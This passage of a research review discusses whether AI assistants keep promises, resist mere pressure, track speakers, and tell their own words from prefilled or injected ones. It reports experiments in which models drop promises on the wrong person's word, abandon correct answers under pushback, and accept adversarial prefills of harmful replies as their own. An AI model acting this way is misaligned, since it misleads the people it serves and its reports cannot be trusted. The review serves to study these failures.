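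Wei and colleagues tested six models. Each cell in the table gives two percentages of runs, the first without the written policy and the second with it. "Fully correct" also requires the assistant to tell the creditor when it drops the promise because a delegate cancelled it or because of a true report that the action is impossible.

| Model | Dropped though nobody cancelled | Carried out after a valid release | Dropped on the wrong person's word | Obeyed a colleague's "go ahead after all" | Fully correct |
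|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 / 6 | 67 / 62 | 18 / 13 | 94 / 89 | 32 / 44 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 / 6 | 53 / 43 | 19 / 5 | 100 / 94 | 36 / 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 / 67 | 32 / 25 | 61 / 56 | 67 / 44 | 25 / 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 / 25 | 4 / 8 | 64 / 21 | 72 / 11 | 35 / 63 |
| gpt-6-luna | 36 / 28 | 21 / 49 | 58 / 24 | 72 / 44 | 29 / 49 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 1 | 8 / 0 | 50 / 81 |

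Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly failed by carrying out promises that the creditor or her delegate had cancelled. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never did this, but without a policy they dropped the promise after a colleague's direct cancellation in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. Sol's average was much lower, at 28%, because it usually checked with the creditor when a colleague only hinted at a cancellation or when the cancellation came from a bot. The policy largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong person. It did little to stop the smaller models from carrying out promises that the creditor or her delegate had cancelled, and it raised gpt-6-luna's rate of doing so from 21% to 49%.

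The column for promises that nobody cancelled is a necessary control. Llama dropped 64% of these, so its 61% in the column for the wrong person's word reflects forgetting rather than obedience. Sol dropped 17%, all because of a flaw in one of the six kinds of promise, in which the creditor asks for an announcement but doesn't supply the text. Sol asked for the text, never received it, and so never posted it.

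The models responded to standing, but also to other cues. In a statistical model that pooled all six and adjusted for the other cues, the odds that the promise would be dropped were about 5.8 times as high when the speaker had standing, and about 1.6 times as high when the speaker outranked the creditor. Rank mattered most when the message was vague. Without the policy, Sol dropped the promise in 22% of runs after a colleague's hint but in 86% after the manager's. When Alice cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead after all, the simplest cue, who spoke last, best explains the results. Without a policy, every model but Sol followed the last speaker in at least two-thirds of these runs, and many acted before the agenda was final.

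### Supplying the rule, the creditor or the status

A model might wrongly drop a promise because it lacks information about the rule or about who is owed the promise, or because it has failed to track whether the promise is still in force. Wei and colleagues tested these explanations by supplying the missing information in episodes without the policy.

A short statement that only the person promised, or someone she names, can release the assistant from a promise reduced unauthorised release from 64% to 37% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 7% in Sol. It barely changed the smaller models' override rates. Showing the model a note of whom it owed the promise to reduced unauthorised release more, to 10% in Qwen3.8-27B and to zero in Sol. But the override rate rose from 53% to 74% in Gemma, from 21% to 37% in gpt-6-luna and from 32% to 47% in Llama. The note still listed the commitment to Alice as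 open after she had cancelled it, and the models acted on the note.

When the note also recorded that Alice had released the assistant, override fell to 32% in Gemma, 24% in Qwen3.5-9B and 3% in gpt-6-luna, but Llama did not improve. Changing the record therefore changed the conduct of most of the models, as functional responsibility requires. The outdated note also shows that a record can change a model's behaviour for the worse. If an airline stored its assistant's promises but not customers' cancellations, the assistant could insist on corrections that customers no longer wanted.

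These notes came from the experimenters, who knew the right answer. Wei and colleagues therefore also had five of the models keep their own ledger, leaving out Sol because it made no overrides. They told each model to record its promises and any later changes, but didn't tell it who was allowed to make the changes. The experimenters wrote only the entry for the original promise. Override fell from 67% to 6% in Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% in Gemma and from 21% to zero in gpt-6-luna. Llama recorded 97% of valid releases but still carried out the promise after 24% of them, so it didn't always act on what it had recorded.

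The ledger alone made unauthorised release worse. Without the policy, the models recorded an invalid cancellation as a release in 42% to 85% of runs, depending on the model, and then usually acted on the entry. All five models did better with the ledger and the policy together than with the policy alone. gpt-6-luna rose from 49% to 83% fully correct. The other four models gained between 4 and 10 points, which could be due to chance.

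Letting Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma write out reasoning had a similar effect to using a larger model. Without the policy, the override rate fell from 67% to 33% for Qwen and from 53% to 9% for Gemma, but unauthorised release increased. Wei and colleagues conclude that size and reasoning help a model keep track of events but don't teach it who may release a promise. Six models are too few to show that this holds generally, and the two Qwen models also differed in numerical precision and in the software that ran them.

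These results are the most direct evidence so far that a model's conduct can depend on the state of a promise and not just on the latest message. However, the experimenters wrote the promise, and a model might respond differently to one it had generated itself.

The workplace was also much simpler than a real one. Every message carried the speaker's name, the colleagues followed scripts, and only the creditor ever answered a question. No episode ran for more than 29 steps, so the results are little evidence about promises that have to last for months. Most runs used a single sample from each model. GPT-6.1 Sol classified whether a message asked the creditor for confirmation or informed her of a dropped promise. Its labels closely matched a human annotator's for requests for confirmation (a kappa of 0.94) but matched less well for notices of dropped promises (0.64), so some of the "fully correct"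 figures are less certain.

### Keeping and correcting an answer under challenge

An assistant that stands by its claims should respond to evidence but not to mere pressure. Many studies report only how often a model changes its answer, which doesn't distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to pressure.

Under pushback, small models abandon correct answers more often than they correct wrong ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested two small models from the Qwen and Llama families with several kinds of pushback, including appeals to authority and emotion. The models abandoned correct answers in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, but corrected wrong ones in only 12.5% and 14.0%. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that this imbalance shrinks as models grow. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters abandoned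 correct answers 3.9 times as often as it corrected wrong ones. The two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the ratio was 0.7 in a Qwen model with 14 billion. The correction rates rest on few cases, so the paper claims only that the imbalance disappears, not that it reverses.

A model that gives up correct answers and corrects wrong ones at equal rates when challenged hasn't shown that it can tell a good objection from a bad one. On yes-or-no questions, a model that reversed half its answers at random would give up half its correct answers and correct half its wrong ones. A responsible speaker would rarely give up correct answers and would usually correct wrong ones, and her corrections would depend on the reasons she was given.

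Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven recent commercial models in about 760,000 short replays. Each replay contains a question, an answer already given, one line of pressure from the user and a request to answer again. A matching replay leaves out the user's line, so comparing the two shows the effect of the pressure. Most of the questions were about whether an everyday action was morally wrong, and Huang and Zhang don't treat any verdict as correct.

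They found that the models that yielded most to one kind of pressure were not generally those that yielded most to another. Some users in the replays stated the opposite opinion, while others disputed the answer without giving an opinion. The average correlation between the models' rankings under these two kinds of pressure was −0.01. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict rose by 38.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively.

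In the replays without pressure, the models' earlier answers to moral questions influenced their later ones. Suppose a model answers "wrong" 80% of the time and "acceptable" 20% of the time, and in this conversation it answered "acceptable". If that answer had no effect on the next one, the model would switch to "wrong" 80% of the time. On the moral questions, all the models switched far less often than they would have if their earlier answers had no effect. This influence goes beyond a model's general tendencies, which is more than behavioural consistency requires.

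It is doubtful, though, that this influence amounts to standing by the answer. Models kept to their verdict slightly more when given a written rationale for it than when given the verdict alone, by about 3 points on average. Filler of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, had much of the same effect. The models apparently kept to their verdicts partly because their side of the conversation contained more text, regardless of its content.

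Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where the right answer is known. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new working. Placing a written derivation in the conversation could make a model less likely to give up its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. If the airline's assistant had explained at length why corrections were free until Friday, it might have been less likely to accept a customer's correct objection.

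Few researchers have tested whether a good reason leads a model to retract a false claim. *Who Flips?* (2026) confronts models with counterarguments to their correct answers but explicitly leaves out the reverse case, in which the model's answer is wrong. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) comes closer by giving models evidence for or against a hypothesis, such as that a drug increases the activity of a gene. On average, every model became more confident after supporting evidence and less confident after contrary evidence, and changed little when the evidence was inconclusive. The size of the changes varied widely between models. This is encouraging, but lowering confidence in a hypothesis falls short of telling someone that an earlier claim was wrong.

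The reason for a change also matters when the claim came from the user. *BeliefShift* (2026) distinguishes revision in response to evidence from drift caused by a model's own bias, and applies the distinction to how well a model tracks a user's changing beliefs across sessions. If Ms Lindqvist says on Tuesday that she needs an aisle seat and on Wednesday that she doesn't mind, the assistant should update its record of her preference, but it shouldn't change the record merely because most passengers prefer windows.

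Most challenge experiments apply pressure only once, but a customer who argues with an airline about a fee rarely stops after one message. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which persuasion over several turns changed models' stances on various subjects.

### Remembering who said what

When several people use the same assistant, it also has to remember who made each claim or promise. If Ms Lindqvist tells the assistant that she will fly on Friday and her travel agent then says Saturday, a memory that keeps only the latest date loses her statement and any record that the two disagreed. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, explain that many memory systems work this way because their designers assumed a single user. Overwriting an old entry makes sense when the same person has changed her mind.

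Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate long workplace conversations in which people reply to one another, disagree and reverse decisions. Each test question comes from a particular member of the group, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. The best memory system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. The best score on questions about changed decisions, such as a rescheduled deadline, was 27.1%. A plain keyword search scored 43.2% overall, which matched or beat most of the purpose-built systems. Yang and colleagues accepted only questions that an ordinary search-based system had failed, so the scores would be higher on everyday questions. But the comparison with keyword search suggests that some memory systems discard information about speakers and wording that the original messages contained.

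Models can answer incorrectly even when they have the right messages. Li (2026) built a test from group conversations totalling more than a million tokens, described in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*. On questions that required combining several people's statements, accuracy was 26% even when the model received the relevant messages. Li also found that timestamps alone were not enough for questions about time, because a system needs to know which version of a decision replaced which. Li works for a company that develops memory systems and so has an interest in showing that existing ones are inadequate, though the results agree with those of Yang and colleagues.

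One possible remedy is to keep the original messages, labelled by speaker, alongside any summary of them. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) describes a system that does this and organises its summaries by person and by group. The system answered 70.85% of the questions in an established test of long conversations, but each conversation has only two speakers, so the score doesn't show how well the system would handle a channel with many.

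These weaknesses limit how far the results on promises apply outside the laboratory. Wei and colleagues labelled every message with its speaker, and most of the models they tested still often obeyed the wrong person. An assistant that loses track of whether Alice or Bob asked for the room cannot apply the rule that only the requester may cancel, even if it knows the rule well.

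## Whether a model can tell its own words from words put in its mouth

In Wei and colleagues' workplace experiment, the experimenters wrote the assistant's promise to Alice, and the models then acted on it. A human assistant might have objected that she had never promised anything. On Keshet's view, a language model could not sincerely make that objection, because it has no perspective from which to own or disown an output. Researchers have tested a narrower question by inserting words into a model's reply and checking whether anything in the model distinguishes them from words it generated.

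### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran such a test on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and on variants trained to avoid refusing requests. The basic version has three steps:

1. The user shows the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks what word comes to mind.
2. The experimenter fills in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
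3. The user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

The models typically answered that "bread" was an accident. This shows little by itself, because anyone who read the exchange could see that it was an odd reply to a sentence about a painting.

Lindsey therefore repeated the test with a change inside the model. As a model reads, each of its layers computes a large set of numbers, called activations, for each token, and the model can use them when it processes later tokens. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model would have answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations, a technique called concept injection, while the model was reading the sentence about the painting, before the word "bread" appeared. The text stayed the same, but Opus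 4.1 apologised less often and was more likely to say that it had meant the word.

Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. In one, Lindsey injected the pattern for a different word to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Injecting the right pattern later, during the user's question about the accident, did not produce a similar drop in apologies. Lindsey also had the models copy out the sentence to check that the injection hadn't overwritten what they had read.

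Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drop in apologies, and many other models showed a smaller one. Lindsey measured each drop against the stricter of two baselines, either no injection or injecting a random word. But the comparison between models used the layer and injection strength that worked best for each model, which tends to exaggerate effects in a sample of this size, so the results are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it usually is.

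### What the model compares the word with

The conversation contains the same words with and without the injection, so a model that judged it from the text alone would give the same answer both times. The answer must therefore depend partly on something the model computed before "bread" appeared. Lindsey proposes that the earlier activations contain a prediction of what the assistant will say, and that the model checks the word against it. Lindsey calls the prediction an "intention" because in a chat the program samples the assistant's words from the model's predictions.

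The habit of apologising that Magnus and colleagues described can't explain the result. A question that mentions an accident may well prompt an apology, but both conditions used the same question, so the habit would have produced the same number of apologies in each.

The check is still a poor test of authorship. When Lindsey injected the matching pattern, the model identified a word it had not produced as its own. Inserting exactly the word the model was about to generate would presumably cause the same error without any injection. A check based only on whether a word was likely might also reject a word the model did produce, such as the "Monday" it samples one time in ten in the "Friday" example.

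After accepting the inserted word, Opus 4.1 made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In one published example, the explanation was so strange that the model withdrew its claim. Treating such an explanation as evidence of an earlier reason is the mistake Shkolnikov calls deferred commitment.

### From simulating characters to reacting to its own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for signs that models respond differently to their own text even when nobody asks about it. They start from the simulator account of language models, which the writer Janus proposed in 2022 and Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed. In pretraining, a model learns to continue any kind of text, whoever is speaking. Its predictions never change the text it is learning from, so it gains nothing by distinguishing its own words from other people's. On the simulator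 account, post-training makes the model play one character, the assistant, but gives it no special connection to that character. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly taken this approach to what a model's "I" refers to.

If the account is right, the airline's assistant is a role the model plays, and the model could play Ms Lindqvist just as well. Asvin G. and Lindsey propose that post-training changes this. It usually trains the model only on the assistant's turns, and it often rewards results rather than accurate prediction. The model may then come to treat the assistant's words as actions that affect its own later input. They call this "enaction" and predict that such a model will be more certain of what comes next when it wrote the preceding text itself.

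They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

With natural logarithms, H is measured in nats. For the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 in the "Friday" example, H is about 0.80 nats. It would be 1.10 if all three days were equally likely and zero if "Friday" were certain.

Asvin G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answer the same 20 questions, then measured each model's entropy as it read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. One model writing unusually predictable text can't alone explain this, since it held for all five. Labelling the text as the assistant's turn lowered the entropy further.

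The effect was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew to 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. There were only two or three models of each size, so other differences between them may have contributed to the increase.

The effect's origin in post-training is clearer, because one developer has published versions of the same model, OLMo-3 32B, from several stages of training. The base model, which has had only pretraining, had essentially the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. After training on example dialogues, it had lower entropy on its own text, but only when the text appeared as the assistant's turn. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it had lower entropy on its own text under any label. Reinforcement learning then widened the gap. Asvin G. and Lindsey were surprised that the first two kinds of post-training were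 enough to produce the effect, because neither trains a model on replies it has just generated. They have no full explanation.

The models also had lower entropy on their own text when every model was playing a pirate or a scientist. In a separate test of one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, entropy was lowest when the model both wrote and read as the ordinary assistant. The assistant character is therefore somewhat special in a post-trained model, which the simulator account doesn't predict, but the model's reaction to its own text isn't limited to that character.

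### The part played by surprise

A simpler explanation is that a model's own text has low surprise. The surprise of a token, S, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. In the example, "Friday" has a surprise of 0.36 nats and "Monday" 2.30. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The surprise of "Monday" is 1.50 nats above the entropy, and that of "Friday" is 0.45 nats below it.

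Asvin G. and Lindsey added tokens of varying probability to fixed texts and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The change roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The coefficient a is the sensitivity to unexpected surprise, and β is the change in uncertainty after a token exactly as surprising as expected. A token like "Monday" tends to make the model less certain of what follows, and one like "Friday" more certain. The sensitivity was similar for chats, web text and the base model. But β was strongly negative in chats and near zero for web text and the base model, so in a chat the post-trained model became more certain even when a token was as surprising as expected.

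They also found patterns of activation that tracked surprise. Pushing the model's activations towards high surprise raised entropy, and pushing them towards low surprise lowered it. Pushing along the patterns that tracked entropy itself changed the output by at most about 0.06 nats. The surprise signal therefore helps determine how certain the model is, while the entropy patterns mostly just accompany that certainty.

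This makes the recognition less impressive, because a famous speech the model has memorised is also unsurprising, though the model didn't write it. Another result suggests the model registers something more. Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the model and the chat format fixed but replaced the model's turns with another model's. The activation patterns for surprise and entropy then pointed in almost unrelated directions. But the replacement turns came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose style or quality might account for some of the difference.

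### Explicit reports use a different mechanism

A post-trained model often settles on a topic before it starts to reply. When Asvin G. and Lindsey repeatedly asked a model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, the post-trained version named the same few foods much more often than the base version. When they then made the post-trained model's reply begin with "Haggis is", its entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis.

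Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to report prefills directly. They told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, and asked it to answer a question and then say whether they had. After it answered, they replaced its stored activations for the user's question with those from a different question. For example, if the model had been asked to think of a food and had freely chosen one, they gave it the stored activations for "Describe haggis". Its answer no longer matched the stored question, and it reported a prefill that hadn't happened. They could produce this error at some point in the reply for all eight topics they tried, including sports and philosophers.

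The reverse swap made the model miss real prefills. In five topics where the model usually detected them, it had given the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 before the swap. Once the stored activations matched the inserted words, that probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The swap worked even when Asvin G. and Lindsey made it just before the model began to assess its answer, so the model seems to compare its answer with the stored question only when it has to give a verdict. This comparison doesn't use the surprise signal. When they applied only the part of the swap that lay along the surprise and entropy patterns, the verdict stayed the same. Applying the rest reproduced the whole effect.

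Swapping the stored activations could reverse the model's verdict on an answer without changing a word of that answer. The model's stated reasons did not reveal this. It had been instructed to look for abrupt changes of style, and in one published transcript it cited a sentence "more poetic than my usual tone".

The two mechanisms may also explain a conflict in earlier research. Asvin G. and Lindsey cite one study in which models preferred their own writing largely because they preferred predictable text, and another in which predictability was a poor guide to whether Llama 3 8B said it had written something. The airline's assistant might similarly continue more confidently from its own promise than from an inserted one, yet wrongly identify which was which when asked. But the evidence on explicit reports comes from one model, well behind the current leaders, answering simple questions. Asvin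 G. and Lindsey didn't test long tasks in which a model's own words alternate with documents and tool output.

### Style, credit and refusal

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with insertions that were harder to spot than "bread". They asked each model to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text that favoured one of the options and asked the model whether the earlier words came from "me" or "not me".

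Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its usual preference, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned unaltered text. With more explicit prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. It also often returned to its usual answer without saying that anything was wrong. When the insertion was a whole earlier reply, it did this in 28% of cases, and it detected the insertion but still followed it in only 4%. When the insertion was the beginning of the current reply, it returned to its usual answer without comment in 12% of cases, and detected the insertion but still followed it in 28%. Across the eight models, the ability to detect insertions was almost uncorrelated with the tendency to resist them (a correlation of 0.08).

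Having another model rephrase the inserted reasoning made the Claude models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Whether a model followed an insertion depended mainly on whether the text agreed with its usual preference. A model can therefore reject an inserted claim because it prefers another answer, without detecting that someone else wrote the claim.

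In long programming tasks, the models relied on even less suitable clues. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. An airline's assistant with this habit would be more likely to acknowledge a promise it had kept than one it had broken. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successful attempts. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages, and its answers changed when Wang and colleagues removed the tags.

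Models also rarely point out replaced text unless asked. In a further test with 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced single turns in ordinary conversations. When the models were asked, Opus 4.6 did best. Given one replaced turn and one original, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. When the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

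Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put Lindsey's question about the accident, word for word, to ten models with public weights. The inserted text was the start of a compliant reply to a harmful request. Where the insertion changed a model's behaviour, the models said they had meant the reply in 25.3% of cases on average. Qwen3-14B was best at distinguishing these replies from its ordinary ones, but it still claimed to have meant 12.7% of them. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters either barely distinguished the two or claimed the inserted replies more often than their ordinary ones.

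The models that disowned a reply mostly gave safety as their reason. Nguyen and colleagues then altered the weights of six models to remove an activation pattern associated with refusing requests, and the difference between ordinary and inserted replies nearly vanished. Removing a random pattern also reduced the difference in most cases, so the refusal pattern is probably not the whole explanation. Still, a model could do well on this test by disowning anything harmful, whoever wrote it. The model had also generated the rest of each harmful reply, so calling the whole reply an accident was only partly accurate.

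Models' answers also depend on how the question is worded. When Nguyen and colleagues asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", three of the Qwen models said no almost every time, whether or not anyone had. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, towards answering yes when asked whether one has detected something, and instead observes how models react without being asked. Nguyen and colleagues trained models to judge more accurately whether they had meant a reply, but this did not improve their answers to the question about tampering.

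### How far to trust a model's reports about itself

In his best-known experiment, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher may inject a "thought", then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. None of the ordinary Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, whereas the prefill test worked best slightly past halfway, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

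Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass this test by noticing that something is odd, without monitoring its own states. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not change its activations. Two models with public weights, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, had reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only choice was between an injection and nothing, but both often reported an injection in the new condition too. When Singh and colleagues also offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. They couldn't repeat the experiment on Claude because outsiders can't access its activations. They don't conclude that models can't introspect.

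Their experiment did not include prefills, and a general sense of oddness is a weak explanation of Lindsey's prefill result. A random word's pattern is as unrelated to the sentence about the painting as the pattern for "bread", but the model became more willing to claim "bread" as its own when the pattern matched. Singh and colleagues also require, for introspection in the strong sense, that a model represent its own states as states, which is harder to meet. A spell-checker compares a word with a dictionary without representing itself as a writer, and a model might compare a word with its prediction in the same way. Lindsey also lists such a representation as a criterion for introspective awareness, and acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of it.

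Other work supports parts of both positions. *Latent Introspection* (2026) limited the injection to the activations stored during the first turn of a conversation, so a later report could reflect the injection only by drawing on those activations. Qwen-32B and two other models still showed signs of detecting it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found detection in open models that its controls could not explain, although the results depended heavily on the prompt. The models could tell that something had happened but not which concept was involved, according to a summary by Singh and colleagues. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that noticing an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, in reply to the objection that models merely detect anomalies.

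A model can also identify a concept correctly but be wrong about where it came from. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into six models that take images as well as text. Only Gemma-3-27B reliably named them. When the image was blank, it named the concept without also reporting it as part of the image in 34.7% of trials. This rate fell to 2.7% when the image showed some other object. It gave only three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. Stronger injections more often led it to report seeing the concept. Gemma was less reliable about a concept's source than about its identity, and ownership depends on getting the source right.

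### Recognising words and answering for them

These experiments are evidence that something in a model distinguishes its own words from inserted ones. Post-trained models react differently to their own text, and some can compare a reply with what they had been about to say. But recognising a sentence as one's own is different from endorsing it. A man can recognise a letter as his own and regret it, and a tenant can accept a lease that her solicitor drafted.

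The table gives four sentences that might appear in the assistant's side of a chat.

| Sentence | Did the model generate it? | Should the assistant answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model tells a customer that corrections are free until Friday | Yes | Yes |
| The airline's program adds the same statement to every first reply | No | Yes |
| A customer asks for a story, and the model writes a dishonest clerk's promise | Yes | No |
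| An intruder adds a promise to the stored history that no customer ever saw | No | No |

In the second case, a model that disowned the statement would be right that it hadn't written it, but the customer could still rely on it. The airline inserted the words and showed them to her as the assistant's, so the assistant has to defend or withdraw them like any other claim. In the fourth case, recognising the insertion would be useful because the assistant could report it instead of acting on it.

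Functional responsibility therefore doesn't require a model to recognise its own text. A promise could guide the models in Wei and colleagues' experiment even though someone else had written it. Responsibility for Tuesday's promise also continues after the airline replaces the model on Wednesday night, because Ms Lindqvist is still waiting for her correction. This holds even though the new model didn't generate the promise and may assign its wording a low probability.

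The check that Lindsey found wouldn't help her much anyway, because it depends on activations from earlier in the same conversation. When she returns in a new chat, the program can give the model a note of the promise, but not the internal state in which the model made it. A log of who wrote each message is much better evidence than the model's answer to "Did you say this?" The log can also link the promise to the assistant without the first-person thought that some philosophers require for moral responsibility.

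An assistant also helps a customer more by withdrawing a claim than by disowning it. If it only tells her "that wasn't me", she doesn't learn whether corrections are still free on Friday. Whoever wrote the original statement, she can act in time once the assistant tells her that it was wrong and the deadline is Thursday.

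## Tests that separate the three, applied to cases

An assistant that withdraws a false deadline may be acting on a record of what it said, or it may produce an apology whenever a customer objects. An engineer can't tell which from a single transcript, but can find out by running the same conversation twice with one change and comparing what the assistant does. If the change affects the assistant's obligations or the claims it can support, its behaviour should change too. Otherwise, its behaviour should stay the same.

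### Six tests on one booking

In each test, the assistant accepted on Tuesday that the customer's surname is Lindqvist, told her corrections were free until Friday, and promised to correct her booking. The airline has since moved the deadline to Thursday, and the correction hasn't gone through yet.

| Test | The two runs | Functionally responsible assistant | Merely consistent system |
|---|---|---|---|
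| Standing | "Leave the booking as it is" comes from Ms Lindqvist, or from a friend in the same chat | Stops for her but not for the friend | Stops both times or carries on both times |
| Challenge | She cites the new fare conditions, or threatens a bad review | Withdraws "Friday" because of the citation, but not because of the threat | Gives way both times or repeats "Friday" both times |
| Withdrawal | She asks whether Friday morning is early enough, before or after the assistant has withdrawn "Friday" | Changes its answer to no, but still treats the spelling as settled | May answer yes both times, even while giving the deadline as Thursday |
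| Editing | An engineer leaves the stored promise alone, or changes "Lindqvist" in it to "Lundqvist" | Acts on the new spelling or queries it | Does the same both times |
| Own words | She says "You told me Friday", or "You told me Sunday" | Answers for Friday and replies that it has no record of Sunday | Apologises both times or denies it both times |
| Unfamiliar situations | Any pair above, in a setting that no script or training dialogue is likely to cover | Behaves as it did before | Often falls back on a stock reply |

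The difference between the two runs is more informative than the success rate in either. In the challenge test, let W stand for withdrawing the claim. The useful measure is

D = P(W | good reason) − P(W | mere pressure).

The score is the share of runs in which a system withdraws the claim after the citation, minus the share in which it does so after the threat. A printed notice never withdraws anything, so it scores 0 − 0 = 0. An assistant that withdraws the claim in every run, whether it gets the citation or the threat, scores 1 − 1 = 0. An assistant that withdraws it in 90% of runs after the citation and 20% after the threat scores 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

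The standing test needs a second pair of runs where the assistant made its promise to the friend. Otherwise, a system that always obeys the account holder would pass without tracking who it made the promise to.

The withdrawal test depends on what the Friday claim supported, which includes "Friday morning is early enough" but not the spelling. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a record format that tracks such dependencies. Every lasting change to a memory, plan or obligation needs an entry before it takes effect, and corrections are added to earlier entries without overwriting them. In their example, a flood-rescue system predicts that a plan will succeed, but its reliability scores contradict the prediction. The system postpones the decision, requests an observation from a drone, and then revises only the part of the plan that depended on the doubtful prediction. Chang and Chang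 present this as an illustration and have not tested the design.

The editing test is meant to find out what drives a system's conduct, not whether the result is good. A system that ignored the record and copied the name from the customer's passport would fail, even though it would serve her better. An assistant that noticed the conflict and asked her about it would also pass, because the edit changed what it did. As a control, the engineer can edit an unrelated entry, such as her seat preference, which should not affect the name correction.

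Editing the text of a conversation may leave part of the model's record of it unchanged. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had drawn it into claiming to be conscious. They then altered the activations it had stored for its own earlier turns, but left the words unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a "language model" every time. The experiment, which they describe as preliminary, suggests that within a conversation a model relies on these stored activations, which are not in the transcript, as well as on the text.

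The own-words test is about who is committed to a statement rather than which program generated it, so an assistant can pass by checking a log that identifies the speaker of each message.

A phone call could make several of these situations unfamiliar at once. Suppose Ms Lindqvist spells her name aloud as "L, I, N, Q, sorry, D before the Q", and the system starts editing the booking before she has finished. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes stored information, a plan or a request that the system can carry out. Her correction arrives after that point, so the system has to undo what it has already done as well as process the correction. They also distinguish between choosing a tool, running it, observing the result and verifying that the result is what the user wanted. The system should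 therefore check the updated booking, correct any mismatch and tell her the outcome. A system that had learned only to reply "All done!" after calling the tool would leave the wrong name in the booking.

### Further conditions for moral responsibility

An assistant could pass all six tests without being a fitting target of blame. The further conditions for blame include that the assistant responds to moral reasons, has some independence from its designers, and knows that an action is its own. Some philosophers also require that it be able to feel.

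Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that a moral agent needs intentional states, an adequate response to moral reasons, and autonomy. It doesn't need consciousness, partly because people competently judge whether something is a moral agent without knowing whether it is conscious. Gudmunsen thinks a machine could in principle respond to moral reasons but still not be responsible, because it might rely on other people's moral judgements. If the airline's assistant warns a customer about a misleading statement only because its developers have decided that such statements are wrong, it may be doing the right thing by deferring to their judgement. On this account, no existing machine is a moral agent, because none is both autonomous and responsive enough to moral reasons.

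### Seven cases

The table applies both sets of conditions to seven cases. The model with a commitment record is assumed to be well designed and to use the record. The person with severe amnesia understands what he is doing but forgets every conversation after ten minutes.

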